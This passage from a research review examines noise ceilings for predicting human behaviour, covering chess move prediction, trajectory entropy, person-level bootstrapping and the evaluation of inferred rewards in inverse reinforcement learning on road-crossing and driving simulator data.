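*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same trend. Several models predicted human moves better as games went on, with a sharp jump near the end. These are model scores, so they give only a lower bound on the ceiling in each phase. The ceiling probably rises too, because networks see far more examples of each opening position than of any later one and should be closest to the ceiling in the opening. Part of the rise may come from selection, since only long games reach the later half-moves.

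Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, report a different pattern, in which accuracy is lowest at around 50 half-moves. They attribute this to the variety of strategic choices in the middlegame. Their predictors are n-gram models, which estimate the next move from how often it followed the same few moves in the training games. The models use at most the previous four half-moves and have no information about the board position or the rules.

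The n-gram models' low point in the middlegame probably comes from the method. The position-only network in *Otter* improved from 44.0% in the opening to 49.3% between half-moves 30 and 79, the range that includes the low point. Because it sees the board, it should have done worse there if people really became less predictable. Four half-moves are nearly the whole game at the start, but by half-move 50 they reveal little about where the pieces are. The fall in coverage that Pleiss and colleagues measured fits this explanation, but their late recovery doesn't, because it depends on tablebases.

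Poorer model selection may also contribute to the decline in the n-gram results. These results are plotted against the number of half-moves used to choose among seven skill-level models, and that choice was correct for 31.7% of games after 16 half-moves and 26.8% after 100. A direct test would run both kinds of predictor on the same games and compare their results on move sequences that were equally common in training. If the n-gram models' decline disappeared, recurrence would be the cause.

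### Difficulty, skill and the choice of strata

Anderson and colleagues used their recurring endgames to study blunders, moves that worsen the result a player could get with perfect play. For each position, they calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders. Raising this share by 0.2 affected the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points, which separates a weak amateur from a strong one. On a dataset with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, features of the position predicted blunders with 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone and 53% for the time remaining.

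This is a good reason to stratify by the state's difficulty before the person's skill. But positions of similar difficulty can still differ in how skill affects blunders. Stronger players blundered less in most kinds of position, but in some of the most frequent individual positions skill made no difference, and in a few the stronger players blundered more. In the 25 positions with over 500 blunders each, the player's rating predicted blunders with an average accuracy of 62%. One heavily repeated position therefore represents its stratum poorly, and a hundred decisions in each of a hundred positions are more useful than ten thousand decisions in one.

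Blunder rates aren't noise ceilings. Players' moves in a position can be very hard to predict even when almost no one blunders, because players can choose different sound moves.

### From steps to whole trajectories

A stratified ceiling applies to the average step. For whole trajectories, the chain rule for entropy adds the steps together. With a fixed start and surroundings that respond predictably, the entropy of T actions is

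H(A₁, …, A_T) = H(A₁) + H(A₂|A₁) + … + H(A_T|A₁, …, A_{T−1})

If the surroundings are random, each term also conditions on the states so far. At 0.395 nats per step given the full history, 32 steps add up to 12.6 nats. Even a perfect model would typically assign a person's exact trajectory a probability of about three in a million, so the share of trajectories a model reproduces exactly is a useless score.

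Every term in the chain rule conditions on the history, so state-only ceilings can't replace these terms. In a game with ten gates, each gate has a red and a blue button, and the exit opens only for players who pressed the same colour at every gate. Half the players always press red and half always press blue. If the recorded state is only the gate number, the state-only entropy is 0.69 nats per gate, or 6.9 nats in total. But the true entropy of the whole trajectory is 0.69 nats, because the first press determines the rest.

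A model that gives each colour a probability of one half at every gate reaches the state-only ceiling. In a rollout, where the model chooses all the actions itself, it gets out only once in 512 attempts on average. A model that always presses red gets out every time, although its log loss is infinite because it gives blue a probability of zero. A per-step ceiling therefore does not limit a rollout statistic such as the success rate.

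Small errors also accumulate when the model receives the full history. Suppose people driving in a simulator have a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step, and the model has a 1% chance. The model's log loss is 0.007 nats per step above the ceiling, but over 100 steps people finish safely 90% of the time and the model 37%. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two success rates to √(D/2), where D is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence over the trajectory. Here D is about 0.64 nats, so the limit is 0.57, and the actual difference is 0.54. If a researcher knows the ceiling only to within 0.02 nats per step, D could be as high as 2 nats over 100 steps even for a model that seems to have reached the ceiling. The limit would then be 1, which is uninformative because two success rates can never differ by more than that.

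Rollout statistics therefore need their own benchmark, which shared scenarios can provide. When 50 people start from the same point on the same map, the starting state repeats exactly, and each person's outcome can be treated as a single decision. If 40 of them cross safely, a predictor that receives only the map can predict at most 80% of the outcomes correctly. The 80% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a model whose rollouts succeed 75% of the time could be behaving like people.

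### Resampling people instead of steps

Correlation between steps from the same person widens an interval more when each person contributes more steps. With m steps per person and a correlation of ρ between any two of a person's steps, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the steps were independent. For 50 people with 100 steps each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, which raises the margin of error for an accuracy of 65% from 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

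Chess papers often ignore the correlation between positions from the same game. Both Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues report margins of 0.1 percentage points on their 884,049 test positions, which matches the formula for independent positions. The positions come from about 18,000 games, or 49 per game. A correlation of 0.05 within games would nearly double the margin. That wouldn't cast doubt on Monroe and colleagues' 1.2-point lead over the previous best system, but it matters more for the 0.2-point gain Zhang and colleagues got by adding search.

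With a bootstrap, the researcher doesn't need to estimate the correlation. The researcher draws people at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's trajectories together, and recalculates the strata's weights, the ceiling and the model's score. The researcher repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Calculating the gap between model and ceiling within each resample accounts for the errors they share. If the conclusion is meant to cover new maps as well as new people, the researcher needs to resample the maps too.

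When a ceiling is based on repeats, the researcher has to exclude every pair made up of a decision and its copy. Drawing people with replacement usually selects some of them more than once, and a person's decisions always match their copies, so counting those matches as agreement would inflate the ceiling.

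## What falling short of the ceiling says about an inferred reward

Researchers compare a policy's score with the noise ceiling. In inverse reinforcement learning, that policy combines an inferred reward with a planner, the set of assumptions about how people turn rewards into actions. A low score shows that something in the combination is wrong, but the fault may be in the reward, the planner, or probabilities that are too confident. The road-crossing and highway study by Kim and colleagues is a good test case because its appendices contain enough detail to separate some of these causes.

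### Two road tasks

Kim and colleagues started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other. The first learns to tell a person's recorded actions from those of the second, the policy, and the reward comes from what the first network learns. The policy learns to collect that reward in the simulator, which makes its actions harder to tell from the person's. The standard version credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Their bounded-foresight version instead uses four policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. Another network, the router, weights the four policies according to the state.

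The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 5,803 episodes from 52 pedestrians and 4,089 from 47 drivers. The drivers' state is much simpler than the pedestrians'. It has 11 measurements: the driver's own speed and lane, plus the speeds and gaps of the nearest cars in three lanes. The table gives scores on the held-out maps and traffic scenarios. The time-to-collision rule uses a small set of action frequencies based on how soon a car would hit the person.

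| Model | Pedestrians: log loss | Pedestrians: accuracy | Drivers: log loss | Drivers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.948 | 68.9% | 0.617 | 79.4% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.170 | 48.5% | 0.674 | 79.4% |
| Bounded foresight | 1.579 | 64.7% | 1.505 | 71.8% |
| Standard adversarial | 15.67 | 54.9% | 4.422 | 62.9% |

Behavioural cloning received the same state as the reward models, so its score is a lower bound on the noise ceiling. It predicted better than the bounded-foresight model by 0.63 nats per step for pedestrians and 0.89 for drivers, so the bounded-foresight model falls short of the ceiling by at least those amounts. The 95% interval for pedestrians is 0.56 to 0.70, and cloning had the lower loss for all 52 people. The true gap is probably larger, because the cloning network overfitted. In one training run, its log loss for pedestrians was 0.74 on the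 training episodes and 0.94 on the held-out maps.

Guessing evenly among five actions gives a log loss of 1.609. The bounded-foresight model barely improves on that for pedestrians, although its top guess is right almost two thirds of the time. For drivers, even its accuracy is poor. They did nothing on 79.4% of the held-out steps, so always guessing "idle" would be more accurate than the model by over seven percentage points. Cloning is exactly as accurate as that constant guess, but it did learn something from the traffic, because its log loss is 0.617, while predicting each action at its overall frequency would give about 0.77.

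### What the shared maps could add

Kim and colleagues report no noise ceiling for log loss or accuracy in the main text or appendices. The shared maps would allow a partial one, because everyone starts a given map in the same place. If the map's seed also fixes the traffic, everyone still waiting after two seconds faces the same cars and has the same history. The share of waiting people who set off at each step then estimates the probability of setting off from exact repeats. This would require the original recordings, because the training episodes leave out the initial wait.

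Exact repeats become rare soon after people set off. If any two pedestrians had a 60% chance of choosing the same action at each step, then after eight steps each would share a path with fewer than one of the 51 others on average. The early repeats also give only a population ceiling, whereas the models were fitted to one person at a time. The drivers' eight held-out episodes cover four scenarios, with about two attempts per scenario, which is just enough to compare a driver's opening moves with that driver's earlier ones.

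After the opening seconds, near-duplicates are more promising for drivers than for pedestrians, because driver states have 11 measurements on which to differ and pedestrian states have 113. The simulator also sets a gap to the same maximum value whenever no car is in range, so states on an open road recur almost exactly. But those are likely to be the easiest steps, so a researcher would have to estimate the ceiling for crowded roads separately.

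### Splitting the gap

If the conditional entropy were known, the whole gap would divide into three parts:

model's loss − conditional entropy = (model's loss − recalibrated loss) + (recalibrated loss − best loss in the class) + (best loss in the class − conditional entropy)

The recalibrated loss is the policy's loss after the researcher corrects its confidence without changing how it ranks the actions. The class contains every policy that the chosen planner could produce from any allowed reward, at any level of confidence. The first part of the gap measures the loss from miscalibrated probabilities, the second measures the loss from a reward that is wrong for this planner, and the third measures the loss that no allowed reward could remove with this planner.

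The best score in a class of reward models is also a ceiling, but it applies to the models rather than to the people. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behavioural cloning searches a class of policies directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches a class of rewards and imitates people only through the policy each reward leads to. The class ceiling can't be higher than the human one, and it can be much lower. Suppose a driver is already in the left lane, where pressing "left" has no effect, and people idle there 95% of the time and press "left" 5% of the time. If the reward depends only on where the car ends up, the planner has to give the two actions equal probability. Its log loss is then 0.69 nats per step, while the conditional entropy of people's actions is 0.20 nats, and no reward of that kind can close the gap.

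At the other extreme, a researcher can let the reward take any value for every state and action. The log-probability reward from Rawat and Rust's extreme case then fits perfectly, whether the planner looks one step ahead or a thousand. The third part of the gap disappears, and researchers can no longer show from predictions alone that the planner is wrong. To test a planner by its fit, they have to restrict the reward.

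The reward network in Kim and colleagues' study had only eight hidden units, which limited the rewards it could represent. The standard model's poor fit could reflect that limit, or it could mean that training failed to find a good reward among those the network could represent. Tests on simulated agents with known rewards would distinguish these explanations. The researchers ran such a test on the router, with the four policies held fixed, and recovered how pedestrians' foresight shifted near cars with a rank correlation of 0.90. They did not test whether the full procedure recovers a reward.

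During training, the researchers also added hand-written terms to the inferred reward. They added up to 100 for crossing successfully and subtracted up to 100 for a collision. For drivers, they subtracted 50 for a crash. The policies' successes and failures therefore don't reflect the inferred reward alone.

### Recalibrating the temperature

Many reward models assume an exponential choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward the action leads to, and β, known as the rationality parameter or, loosely, the temperature, sets how consistently people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always take the best action. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for inferring rewards from human feedback treat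 β as fixed.

To recalibrate a finished policy q, a researcher raises its probabilities to a power β and rescales them to add up to 1:

q_β(a|s) = q(a|s)^β / Σ q(b|s)^β

The researcher picks the β with the lowest log loss on separate trajectories, then scores the result on the test trajectories. For example, if a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and people take the first action 80% of the time, its log loss is 0.80 nats. Setting β to 0.36 changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20 and lowers the loss to 0.50. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and the improvement of 0.30 nats comes entirely from making the probabilities less extreme.

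We can learn little from this part of the gap about what people want. Under Boltzmann rationality, halving β has the same effect as halving every reward, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses this equivalence to compare models of human preferences fairly, by giving each one its best scale from a fixed list. If a planner allows for its own future mistakes, flattening its finished policy only approximates the effect of lowering β. To get the exact policy, the researcher would have to plan again for each β.

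Kim and colleagues don't report a temperature refit, but their accuracy figures show roughly how much one might matter. Keep only a model's top guess at each step, give it a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy, and split the rest evenly among the other four actions. This discards most of the policy's information, yet it lowers the log loss every time:

| Model | Reported log loss | Using top guesses only | Behavioural cloning |
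|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, bounded foresight | 1.579 | 1.139 | 0.948 |
| Pedestrians, standard | 15.67 | 1.314 | 0.948 |
| Drivers, bounded foresight | 1.505 | 0.986 | 0.617 |
| Drivers, standard | 4.422 | 1.174 | 0.617 |

So poorly calibrated probabilities account for at least 0.44 of the 0.63-nat gap between bounded foresight and cloning for pedestrians, and at least 0.52 of the 0.89-nat gap for drivers. Recalibration shrinks the difference between the two reward models even more, from 14.1 nats to 0.17 for pedestrians. Each wrong guess by the standard model adds about 35 nats to its total loss, which corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of one in a quadrillion. Recalibration might also help cloning, because it overfitted, so a fair comparison would recalibrate every model.

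Other results in the appendices also show log loss changing while the reward stays fixed. With the pedestrians' reward and policies frozen, training the router for 10,000 steps instead of stopping early raised the log loss from 1.50 to 2.20 but lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. For drivers, one of the four policies alone had a log loss of about 2.7. In the two runs the researchers analysed, averaging all four with equal weights reduced it to between 1.5 and 1.6, and the router reduced it by only another 0.09.

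More than 90% of that improvement therefore came from plain averaging, which makes overconfident probabilities less extreme regardless of the policies' foresight. Four policies with the same foresight and different random seeds might have done nearly as well. The router mattered more for accuracy, which in one run rose from 65.1% with the single policy to 68.8% with equal weights and 72.0% with the router.

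### A mismatch that temperature can't fix

Drivers idled on 79% of the held-out steps, while the bounded-foresight policy gave idling an average probability of 72% in the same states. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), who collected the driving data, had already reported in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* that people idle more than agents fitted to them. They mention two kinds of explanation from earlier research on Atari games, the effort of acting and limits on how fast people can respond.

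Effort belongs in the reward, because a driver who dislikes pressing keys would press them less. Slow responses belong in the planner, because the driver wants to act but can't do so in time. The simulator may also contribute, because it locked people's controls for 0.2 seconds during a lane change but didn't lock the agents'. All three would produce extra idling in the recordings. A researcher could pay drivers for each key press, which should reduce idling if effort is the cause and have much less effect if slow responses are.

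### Different measures, different winners

Rollouts rank the policies differently from log loss. Kim and colleagues compared each policy's success rate with the person's own rate on the held-out maps. The average difference was 17.8 percentage points for bounded foresight, 19.0 for behavioural cloning and 28.0 for the standard model. The time-to-collision rule had the second-lowest log loss, but its average difference was 51.4 points. People succeeded 51.9% of the time, so this rule almost never got across.

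Here the researchers do calculate how well a perfect model would score. Each person had only eight held-out episodes, so even a policy with exactly the right success rate would appear to be off by 12.2 points on average. They therefore don't treat differences in this measure as differences between models. The measure is even less informative for the drivers. People overtook every car in 14.6% of episodes, so a policy that never did would be off by 14.6 points. Cloning was off by 14.1 points, the standard model by 12.3 and bounded foresight by 11.9.

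Cloning does worse in rollouts partly because its mistakes compound. As Tran and colleagues explain, one error can take the model to a state absent from its training data, where its next predictions are worse. The cloned pedestrians succeeded 13.6 points less often than the real ones. The adversarial policies trained in the simulator, where they learned from their own mistakes with the help of added bonuses and penalties. A good rollout is therefore weak evidence for the inferred reward. A high log loss is also weak evidence against it.

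### How much the ceiling matters

An error in the ceiling affects the normalised score differently before and after recalibration. The table uses the pedestrian results for bounded foresight, with an even guess as the baseline:

| Assumed lowest log loss | Score as reported (1.579) | Score using top guesses only (1.139) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.322 (cloning, tested on its own training data) | 0.02 | 0.37 |
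| 0.800 (hypothetical) | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 0.948 (cloning, held-out maps) | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 1.200 (hypothetical, from poorly matched states) | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The first row comes from earlier runs in which Kim and colleagues trained and scored their models on the same episodes. Mistaking that figure for the ceiling would roughly halve the recalibrated score, while a ceiling based on poor matches would make the model look better than perfect. But as reported, the model scores below 0.1 whichever ceiling is used. Recalibration should therefore come first, because an accurate ceiling helps little while overconfidence accounts for most of the loss.

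### Why reaching the ceiling would not identify the reward

A gap that survives recalibration counts against the model, because it shows that people's actions depend on the recorded state in some way that the reward and planner together fail to reproduce. But closing the gap would not show that the reward is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a person as a pair, a reward and a planner that converts it into a policy, and many pairs produce the same policy. For example, a planner that maximises a reward behaves identically to one that minimises its negative, so even perfect knowledge of the policy can't show which pair is right.

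The same ambiguity arises between ordinary assumptions about foresight. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 73% of the time and otherwise waits. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, this fits a value of 1 for stepping out and 0 for waiting. The pedestrian might look one step ahead and value progress at 1, or look two steps ahead, value progress at 4 and value the near miss that follows at −3. Both explanations fit perfectly, but they differ in how much the pedestrian minds near misses. If the researcher removes the cars, the first still predicts stepping out 73% of the time, while the second predicts 98%.

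Kim and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, where two methods inferred similar rewards but had very different fits. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeating the bounded-foresight method with a different random seed gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner altered the reward only slightly more than changing the seed did. This agreement doesn't show that either reward is correct, since both methods used the same data, the same kind of reward network and the same added bonuses. The researchers don't treat the reward as the person's true one or apply it to environments that work differently.

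Holding out whole maps doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the new maps follow the same rules as the old ones, so errors in the reward and the planner can still cancel. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity in how the reward is represented, such as its scale, from ambiguity that new environments can remove, and shows that a few well-chosen environments can be enough to remove the latter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if two rewards depend only on the state and lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant.

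These results assume that people act optimally, so they don't solve the problem of an unknown planner. A researcher can vary the planner and the reward separately. For example, adding time pressure, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a test of foresight, changes the planner, while changing the penalty for a collision changes the reward. A reward that still predicts well when only time pressure changes is more credible than one that has to be refitted each time.

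Researchers have also tested inferred rewards against evidence from outside the task. Lee and colleagues predicted drivers' self-reported impulsivity from inferred rewards with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 from measures such as average speed and task score. However, they used only rewards that had already correlated with impulsivity in the same 47 people, which biases the comparison in favour of inferred rewards. In *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior* (Jeong and Ahn, 2026), 309 people performed the road-crossing task. For people left out of the fitting, inferred rewards predicted self-reported risk-taking with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for summaries of behaviour.

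An inferred reward can therefore carry information about a person even when its policy predicts their actions badly. Lee and colleagues leave open whether it is also the reward the person experiences, and they propose to study this by comparing inferred rewards with activity in brain regions that respond to value.
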